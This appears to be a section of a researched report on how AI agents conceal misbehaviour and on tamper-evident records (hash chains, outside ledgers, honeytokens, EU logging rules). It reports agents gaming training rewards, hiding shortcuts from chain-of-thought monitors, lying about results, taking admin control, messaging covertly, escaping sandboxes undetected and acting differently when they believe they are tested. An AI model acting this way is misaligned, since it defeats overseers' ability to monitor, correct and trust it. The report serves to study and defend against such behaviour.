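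Google later saw something similar in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the terms the model used, fell by 61% over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

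The 61% is easy to mistake for a fall in cheating. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the counts were roughly these:

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled, while shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. Someone who searched the reasoning for the usual terms would have reported a big improvement in a run where cheating increased.

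Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the affected run. That run was small and not part of any production model, so its percentages may not apply to larger runs.

A 2026 result from OpenAI is more reassuring. The company had discovered that it accidentally graded the chain of thought while training several models it had released. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear sign that this made the models' reasoning less useful to monitors, though it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI shared an early draft with the reviewers and revised it to address their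 most important criticisms.

Both companies' results may be right, because OpenAI's accidental grading may have put less pressure on the models to hide shortcuts. OpenAI still expects enough pressure to make reasoning less useful to monitors, and it kept its policy of trying not to grade the models' reasoning.

In Google's run, the model left out something true, which Bell and Whaley would call hiding. Leaving a decoy would have meant adding something misleading, and the published figures don't show that the model did that.

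### Where OpenAI's agents learned to cheat

Training can also reward a shortcut that the scorer doesn't detect. After the July intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from the training of the models involved and found that cheating had become more common during training. Most of it involved looking up answers on public websites or in the version history of code.

One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it access the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time, on a site with no way to set the time. It took administrator control of its machine to change the time, and training rewarded that too.

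The agents' habit of leaving messages for one another developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test something. Other agents found the notes and sometimes inferred that they could use the same system to collaborate. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced this behavior.

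In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Anyone who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the increase.

Impossible tasks contributed too. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. These make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

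OpenAI measured these trends by reviewing the models' reasoning, so its counts could miss shortcuts that didn't appear there. The true increase in cheating could therefore be larger than measured, or smaller if the reasoning revealed a larger share of the shortcuts as training went on. The rewards are a likely cause of the increase, but other things about the models were changing at the same time.

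OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training of its most advanced models. Whether this teaches them to hide misbehavior depends on what happens after an alert. If staff fix a faulty task or stop the run, the agent gains no reward by keeping misbehavior out of its chain of thought, but it would if alerts lowered its score. Even if alerts never affect the score, a developer that trains several versions and keeps the one with the fewest alerts might be selecting the one that hides misbehavior best.

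### Awareness of being watched

An agent that hides its shortcuts only when someone is watching needs some idea of when it is being watched. Recent models often consider whether they are. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

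凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these results, adds that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. It also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them about a monitor.

The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 could tell a test from real work, because the model might have considered the same possibility equally often in its ordinary jobs. The figure also doesn't show whether the thought changed what the model did.

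Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to answering this, because it uses the model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, this activity linked a belief about being tested to a choice the model made. For three other recent Claude models the figure was 32–36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the belief made the model behave better or worse. Anthropic has also found that the earlier Mythos 5 didn't always put thoughts about being tested into words, so searching the transcripts alone would undercount them.

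*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a direct test of the effect on behaviour. The agent had an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs its instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a few days' work on one test environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

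This is a serious problem for anyone who uses test logs to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. At Fable 5.2's rates, 1,000 logs from the labelled test would contain about 70 cases of cheating, while the same number from the unlabelled one would contain about 340. Reading the labelled test's logs carefully could not correct the difference, because they would accurately record an agent that was behaving unusually well.

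Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the original test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

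Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. An investigator who finds such reasoning in a transcript may not be able to tell from the transcript alone whether it is a sincere mistake or an excuse.

### A growing ability to hide

An agent also needs skill to keep evidence out of its reasoning. OpenAI tested whether models could control what their chains of thought contained, and the models did surprisingly badly, which was good news for monitoring. But Cheng noted in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still better at controlling its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the benchmark that measures this skill did not exist yet.

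UK AISI's December results suggest that concealment is getting easier. According to 凤凰网, without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve only six-minute problems without written working. Recent models were also better at keeping a subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

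In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations.

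*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on these tests, concludes that many properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Would training produce deliberate decoys?

The argument that agents will learn to leave decoys starts from this growing ability. Extra actions also take an agent little effort, and agents already reason about how a scorer will judge them. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, although their reasoning remained transparent.

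Fable 5.2 also nearly led a person to dismiss correct alerts, though through a false description rather than a decoy. Automated graders had marked some of its runs as cheating. After skimming the transcripts, peralice suspected that the graders had bugs because of what the model had written. A closer look showed that the model had lied. The numbers it gave for its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to matter.

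The main objection is that no known training signal rewards agents for misleading human investigators. Investigators usually arrive after the scorer has graded the agent, so misleading them doesn't reinforce the behaviour. Each decoy also adds log entries that could expose the agent. In the METR post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) judges that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misconduct from human reviewers. In recent incidents, agents left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and logs.

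Decoys also use up time and tokens that the agent could spend on its task. With a penalty of 2 points, a decoy that lowers visibility by one percentage point is worth 0.02 points, and one that lowers it by ten is worth 0.2. If the agent loses 0.05 points of work for each decoy, only the second is worthwhile. Extra activity would hardly distract a program that checks for one specific thing, so decoys would seldom be worthwhile against it.

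The objection about training signals is weaker when the scorer is a language model that reads the agent's work. Investigators use similar models as analysis agents. A habit that an agent learned because it misled the scorer might therefore mislead the investigators' tools too, even if the agent had no investigator in mind.

Training can also spread a trait that earns no reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares this to the long tail of the widowbird. Long tails go together with other traits that help the bird leave descendants, although a longer tail does not itself help. The paper describes the effect in models with a form of the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

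change in a trait's average level = covariance between the trait and how strongly training reinforces each output

Suppose 10% of runs contain misleading extra actions. Those runs succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest, only because persistent agents are more likely both to succeed and to take extra actions. If each round of training copies only the successful runs and these success rates stay the same, the share of runs with misleading actions rises to 11.8% after one round, 22% after five and 41% after ten. If the misleading actions took so much effort that those runs failed more often than the rest, the same training would make them rarer.

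Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to check whether decoys become more common during training, and why.

On the evidence so far, training seems more likely to teach agents to leave things out than to plant decoys meant to mislead people. Leaving out a sentence takes almost no effort, and Google's run shows that a penalty can encourage it. Decoys take extra work, and would most plausibly come from a habit learned by gaming automated scorers.

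### Telling ability from inclination

We don't know whether agents that can mislead investigators are inclined to do so. UK AISI's researchers tested ability rather than inclination when they told models to leave a subject out of their reasoning. The falsified tool calls in July suggest an inclination, but only to deceive a scorer.

Researchers could measure both an agent's ability to leave a misleading log and its inclination to do so by giving the same model the same tasks under different conditions. To test ability, they would tell the agent to take a forbidden shortcut and leave a log that misleads the reader. To test inclination, they would make the shortcut tempting but not tell the agent to take it or hide it. They would tell each agent, at random, that nobody will read its log, that a program will, or that a person will.

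Investigators who don't know what each agent was told would then mark any action that had no use in the task and drew attention away from the shortcut. The marked actions in the group that expects no reader would show how often ordinary noise looks like a decoy. If marked actions are more common among agents that expect a person to read the log, some of them are probably deliberate.

| When told to mislead | Without instructions, when expecting a person | What it suggests |
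|---|---|---|
| Investigators often reach the wrong conclusion | No more apparent decoys than when expecting no reader | Ability without a detected inclination |
| Investigators often reach the wrong conclusion | More apparent decoys | Ability and inclination |
| Investigators usually find the shortcut | More apparent decoys | Inclination with little ability |
| Investigators usually find the shortcut | No more apparent decoys | Neither detected |

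If noise produced an apparent decoy in 2% of runs, and this rose to 5% when agents expected a person to read the log, researchers would need about 600 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To find out whether training was responsible, they could train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for visible shortcuts and one without, and compare them at several stages of training.

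The agents might recognise the experiment as a test, so the researchers would need to measure that too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and also examined how well the models could distinguish tests from real use and how inclined they were to do so.

If 600 runs contained no decoys, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 out of 20,000 agents would leave decoys.

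## What records can an agent not falsify?

If agents are getting better at hiding what they do, investigators need records that stay reliable when an agent tries to mislead them. Cryptography can prove that nobody has changed a record since it was made, but not that the record was true when made. If an agent deletes 40 files and its software writes "deleted 4 files", a cryptographic check will confirm only that the false entry hasn't changed. Whether an entry was true when made depends on where it was recorded, and especially on whether the agent can influence the program that records it.

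### A three-entry hash chain

A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes if the text changes. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to timestamp documents.

Suppose an agent deletes 12 files, then 40, then 5. As a toy hash, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new number and keep the last two digits. With an agreed starting value of 50, the chain is:

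1. 7 × 50 + 12 = 362, so the hash is 62.
2. 7 × 62 + 40 = 474, so the hash is 74.
3. 7 × 74 + 5 = 523, so the hash is 23.

An investigator checks the log by repeating the calculation.

| What somebody did to the log | What the check finds | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed 40 to 4 | The second hash should be 38, but the log has 74 | Yes |
| Deleted the entry for 40 | The last hash should be 39, but the log has 23 | Yes |
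| Cut off the end, removing the entry for 5 | 62 and 74 are both correct | No |
| Changed 40 to 4 and recalculated the later hashes | 62, 38 and 71 are all correct | No |

To detect the last two changes, the investigator needs a copy of the final hash, 23, stored where the forger could not reach it. The shortened log ends in 74 and the rewritten one in 71, so neither matches. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, numbers and chains its log entries, but it can detect a complete rewrite by a privileged user only by checking the log against such an outside copy.

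The copy protects only the entries made before it. If an agent acts once a second and the system stores a hash elsewhere every hour, up to 3,600 entries are unprotected at any time. The toy hash is far too weak for real use because it has only 100 possible values, so a forger could easily find other numbers that end in 23. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

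### Protecting entries made before a break-in

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a log that protects its older entries even if an intruder takes over the machine that keeps it. The method works as follows:

1. Before logging starts, the machine agrees on a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. For each entry, the machine encrypts the text and adds it to a hash chain. It then uses the current key to calculate an authentication code, which nobody can produce without that key.
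3. The machine replaces the key and permanently erases the old one, using the rule: next key = hash(current key).

Suppose an intruder takes over just after entry 500 and finds key 501. The intruder can calculate keys 502 and 503, but cannot run the hash backwards to get key 500. The intruder can therefore delete old entries but not replace them with convincing false ones. The trusted computer knows the first key, so it can calculate all the others and find where the log was altered. It can also detect if the intruder cuts off the end of the log, because a properly finished log has a closing entry, and the intruder lacks the key to write one at an earlier position.

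Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can protect entries made after an intruder takes over the machine, because the machine will then log whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion. Preventing that takes something like a write-once disc or paper. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

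This design helps against an agent that starts with an ordinary account and later takes administrator control, because the record of its earlier attempts survives. It does little if the agent controls its sandbox from the start. Schneier and Kelsey also say the design is unnecessary where a fast, reliable connection lets the machine send each entry elsewhere immediately. This is often practical for agents, since many already depend on a constant connection to a model running elsewhere.

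### Checking a log of 80 million entries

A plain hash chain is slow to check because the investigator has to go through it entry by entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead. With eight entries, the program hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, it supplies the entry and three hashes, one each for entry 4, entries 1–2 and entries 5–8. An auditor can calculate the root from these and compare it with a copy saved earlier.

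Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof that an entry is in it, so a proof for a log of 80 million entries needs about 27 hashes. For a log that size, Crosby and Wallach's prototype could prove an entry's presence with 3 KB of data, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

Crosby and Wallach, unlike Schneier and Kelsey, distrust the logging machine from the beginning. In their design, the machine must be able to prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, which exposes a machine that rewrites earlier entries. But a dishonest machine could show different histories to different auditors, so the auditors have to compare the root hashes they receive from the log's hash tree. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody audits the log. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind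 of tree across the internet.

The calculations need little computing power. The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core in 2009. At that rate, logging the 20 million entries in the July 2026 cache would have taken a little over three hours.

### A perfect seal on a false record

METR found that the July agents began cryptographically signing messages on their board after other agents impersonated them. A signature could show which key signed an order, but not whether the order was sensible or its claims were true.

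In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same limit on agents' records. An agent's harness, the software that runs it and passes on its tool calls, normally also writes the transcript. The researchers added a hash chain to the harness of aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger kept outside the harness exposed the false records in all 28.

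Harnesses also produce misleading records without any intervention by researchers. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent three at once, the harness rejected them and asked for one, but recorded neither the model's message nor the rejection. It left messages out of the record for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, and the records looked complete. These omissions were noise, but an investigator who noticed the missing calls might well have suspected tampering.

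Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made small changes to copies of 115 records, then asked models and people whether anyone had altered the versions they read. The best model spotted 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Three people read each copy, and the human readers spotted 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

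The outside ledger has two parts, because a harness must both call the model and act on the computer. One part logs everything that passes between the harness and the model. The other logs every program that starts and every file that changes. A script then compares the ledger with the transcript to find events the transcript omits and transcript entries with no match in the ledger, which may be invented.

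The researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began, and this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, while the check for omissions flagged 15 in which SWE-agent had actually dropped calls. In an earlier trial, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions that the researchers had listed in advance. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and further exceptions reduced the total to one. Anyone who uses such a comparison will probably need to learn the quirks of each record format first.

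The researchers also had a model that knew all the comparison's rules try to defeat it. The model got 35 fabrications through by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record. After a one-line fix, all 50 of its further attempts failed, though the stricter version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

In the hardest test, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of messages to the model contained the false result. The log of programs had the real exit code, which exposed all 11 cases. When agents falsified tool calls in July, a copy of the messages sent to the model could have repeated the false outputs, but a log of the programs that ran, kept outside the agent's container, should have contradicted them.

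Dai and colleagues tested five harnesses on tasks of at most seven minutes, and mostly assumed that the operator, whoever runs the system, was honest. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator. One remedy is to compare the ledger with the model provider's copies. Dai and colleagues did this for 708 model calls, and every copy matched exactly. In July, however, OpenAI was both the operator and the provider, so its copies would not have been independent.

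### The email missing from a valid log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a missing entry. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four.

Every signature in the log is valid, but the fourth email shows that the log is not a complete record of what left the account. The email does not prove that the agent hid anything. The agent may have sent it by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To find out which happened, the firm would need the gateway to record which program sent each email.

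The example also shows why it matters which system records an approval. For another email, the agent's chat window logged that a user had clicked to confirm, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of an approval. The firm's policy required approval from that server, so this email alone disproves the firm's claim if the server's log is complete.

Confirming such a claim takes much more evidence than disproving it, because the firm needs a record that would have caught every email. Zhao proves that no amount of signing can confirm that every action followed the policy if the agent's side could leave out an action without changing any independent record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which chains agents' logs and stores proofs of them on a blockchain, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

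### HANSARD's recording design

HANSARD, the architecture whose evidence tiers set how far an investigator may go in assigning blame, also specifies how to record. Sardianos and colleagues assume that agents know an investigation may follow and that part of the logging system may be helping them. Their main recording requirements are:

- The recorder must be outside the agents' influence.
- The record must show whether anything is missing from a monitored channel, as well as whether anyone has altered it.
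- Investigators must be able to combine records from several organisations without any of them revealing how its system works inside.
- The same record must serve both live monitoring and later investigation.

HANSARD would place recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and handoffs of work to another agent. The recorders are ordinary programs, so instructions hidden in the text they record cannot steer them. They keep their signing keys in protected hardware, number and chain their entries, and continually publish root hashes in a public log. Before the system starts, its operator must also publish a list of the channels it monitors and the known channels it does not. Investigators could then tell whether missing evidence was lost or never collected.

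HANSARD is a design, and Sardianos and colleagues report no test of it. The ledger in *Hearsay* is a partial test of the same idea. It covers model calls and the effects of tool calls, but it has no separate recorders for memory, delegation or messages between agents.

The July message board illustrates the main weakness that Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge. The agents wrote their messages as folder names, so a recorder on their official message channel would have recorded none of them, and its numbering would have had no gap. A recorder on tool calls could have captured the commands that created the folders, but someone would still have had to recognise the folder names as messages.

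### Sequence numbers and exact times

If a recorder numbers its entries and the log runs 811, 812, 814, entry 813 is missing, and software can raise an alarm as soon as 814 arrives. The recorder has to assign the numbers, because an agent that controls the numbering can delete an entry and renumber the rest. An action that never reaches the recorder leaves no gap. Losing the last entry also leaves no gap, so the recorder should write entries at regular intervals to show that it is still running, and a closing entry when it stops.

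These measures would have closed some of the gaps in the July records, but not all of them.

| Gap in the July records | What would have closed it |
|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | A timestamp on each entry, from a clock outside the agent's container |
| Container resets erased recent parts of transcripts | Sending each entry elsewhere as it was written (numbers alone would only have shown the gap) |
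| Some transcripts broke off early | A numbered closing entry for each run |
| Agents may have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July | A daily root hash of the board, stored where agents could not reach it |
| Some agents may be missing from both the transcripts and the board | A numbered list of every run that OpenAI launched |
| Falsified tool calls | An outside record of the commands that ran (numbers and times would not have helped) |

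The end of an agent's activity can be missing from its transcript. In METR's sample of board messages, one agent wrote a message about 30 minutes after its transcript stopped, and another wrote one two hours after. METR calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the board, though it believes this is an overestimate.

METR estimated the missing times by finding moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spacing the actions between them evenly. It tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each from its neighbours. 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the real time. But known times tend to occur close together, so the test is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate over long stretches without any. METR would not have needed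 to estimate times if a recorder had stamped each entry when it was logged.

The agent must also be unable to change the clock, since one of OpenAI's agents took control of its machine during training to change the time. The ledger in *Hearsay* has a public service timestamp its latest entry so that it doesn't have to rely on its own machine. Even clocks that nobody has tampered with disagree slightly. If two clocks may differ by two seconds, their timestamps can't establish the order of events one second apart, but sequential numbers assigned by a single recorder can.

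### Planted credentials and files

Investigators can also set a trap in advance with a honeytoken, a fake credential or file that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. For example, a company might leave a key called "backup-admin" in a settings file. The key opens nothing, but the server that checks keys raises an alarm if anyone tries it. Bell and Whaley would call this kind of deception inventing.

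The alarm raised when someone tries a planted key is good evidence because it comes from the server, so an agent cannot prevent it by editing its own transcript. False alarms should also be rare because ordinary work never involves the key, which largely avoids the base-rate problem. If the company plants a different key in each place, it can also tell which file leaked from the key that was tried. Planted files are less reliable than planted keys because backup programs and virus scanners open files all the time.

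With agents, the use of a honeytoken still strongly suggests real access, but it is weaker evidence of intent. An agent that is stuck may open every file it can find and try any key it comes across. In an invented example, 1,000 agents find a planted key. Fifty of them are trying to get access they know they shouldn't have, and 80% of those try the key. The other 950 are only exploring, and 10% of those try it. That produces 135 alarms, of which only 40, or about 30%, come from the agents with bad intentions. If the agents had been clearly told not to use any credentials they found, every use of the key would be a violation, whatever the motive.

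A honeytoken may not identify the agent that found it. If the Hugging Face credentials that an agent posted on the July message board had been honeytokens, any of the hundreds of agents that read the board could have set off the alarms.

The absence of a honeytoken alert proves little, because an agent may read a planted key and have no use for it, or suspect a trap and leave it alone. An agent that recognises honeytokens could also set them off on purpose, as a decoy. Investigators' own analysis agents can cause false alarms by testing credentials they find in a log, so somebody needs to keep a list of the planted ones.

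### What good records cost

Transcript text takes fairly little space to store. Dai and colleagues calculate that their ledger needs to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, though theirs was 2.78 times the size because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. At about four bytes a token, 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each come to about 10 GB, and the larger ledger would add about 29 GB. Keeping copies of every changed file and all network traffic could take far more space.

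How much recording slows an agent depends on whether the agent has to wait for the recorder. If each action must wait five milliseconds for the recorder to confirm its entry, 100,000 actions take about eight minutes longer. A recorder outage would also stop the agent. If the agent doesn't wait, the latest entries can be lost in a crash, and these may be the ones that explain the crash. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims for less than a millisecond per entry. Sardianos and colleagues give no estimate of the delay for HANSARD and leave open whether it would be acceptable in a busy system.

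A permanent record can conflict with privacy, because an agent's log can contain its users' emails, medical questions and customer lists, and the people concerned may have a right to have them erased. Deleting an entry from a simple hash chain breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and later erasing it, while keeping the hashes and the record of each decision. The chain still verifies, but nobody can read the erased content, including an investigator who needs it. Zhao recommends that the independent record keep only the fields needed to check a particular claim.

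Logs also contain secrets, because agents print passwords and keys as they work. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps its transcripts and credentials under the same hidden folder in the user's home directory. Anyone who copies the whole folder as evidence also copies working keys, and an intruder who finds it gets both the transcripts and the keys. Schneier and Kelsey's encryption reduces this risk because an intruder cannot read entries made before the break-in, and the trusted computer can limit which kinds of entry a reviewer can read.

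### The EU's record-keeping duty

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as Zhao quotes it, will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and those built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. Many agents will not count as high-risk, so the requirement will not apply to them.

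The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

Zhao criticizes Article 12 for requiring records without specifying which ones would settle a given claim or who should write them. Technical standards could fill in some of these details, but the European and international standards on AI logging were still unfinished in September 2026. A draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident records, but its minimum list of fields covers the action an agent requested and leaves out details such as the recipient of an email.

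The Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider this short, since intruders can go unnoticed for a long time and lawsuits take even longer. They suggest keeping the hashes for years, even if the logs' contents are deleted sooner. The hashes could later prove that a surviving copy of a log is genuine, but they could not recover a log if no copy survived.
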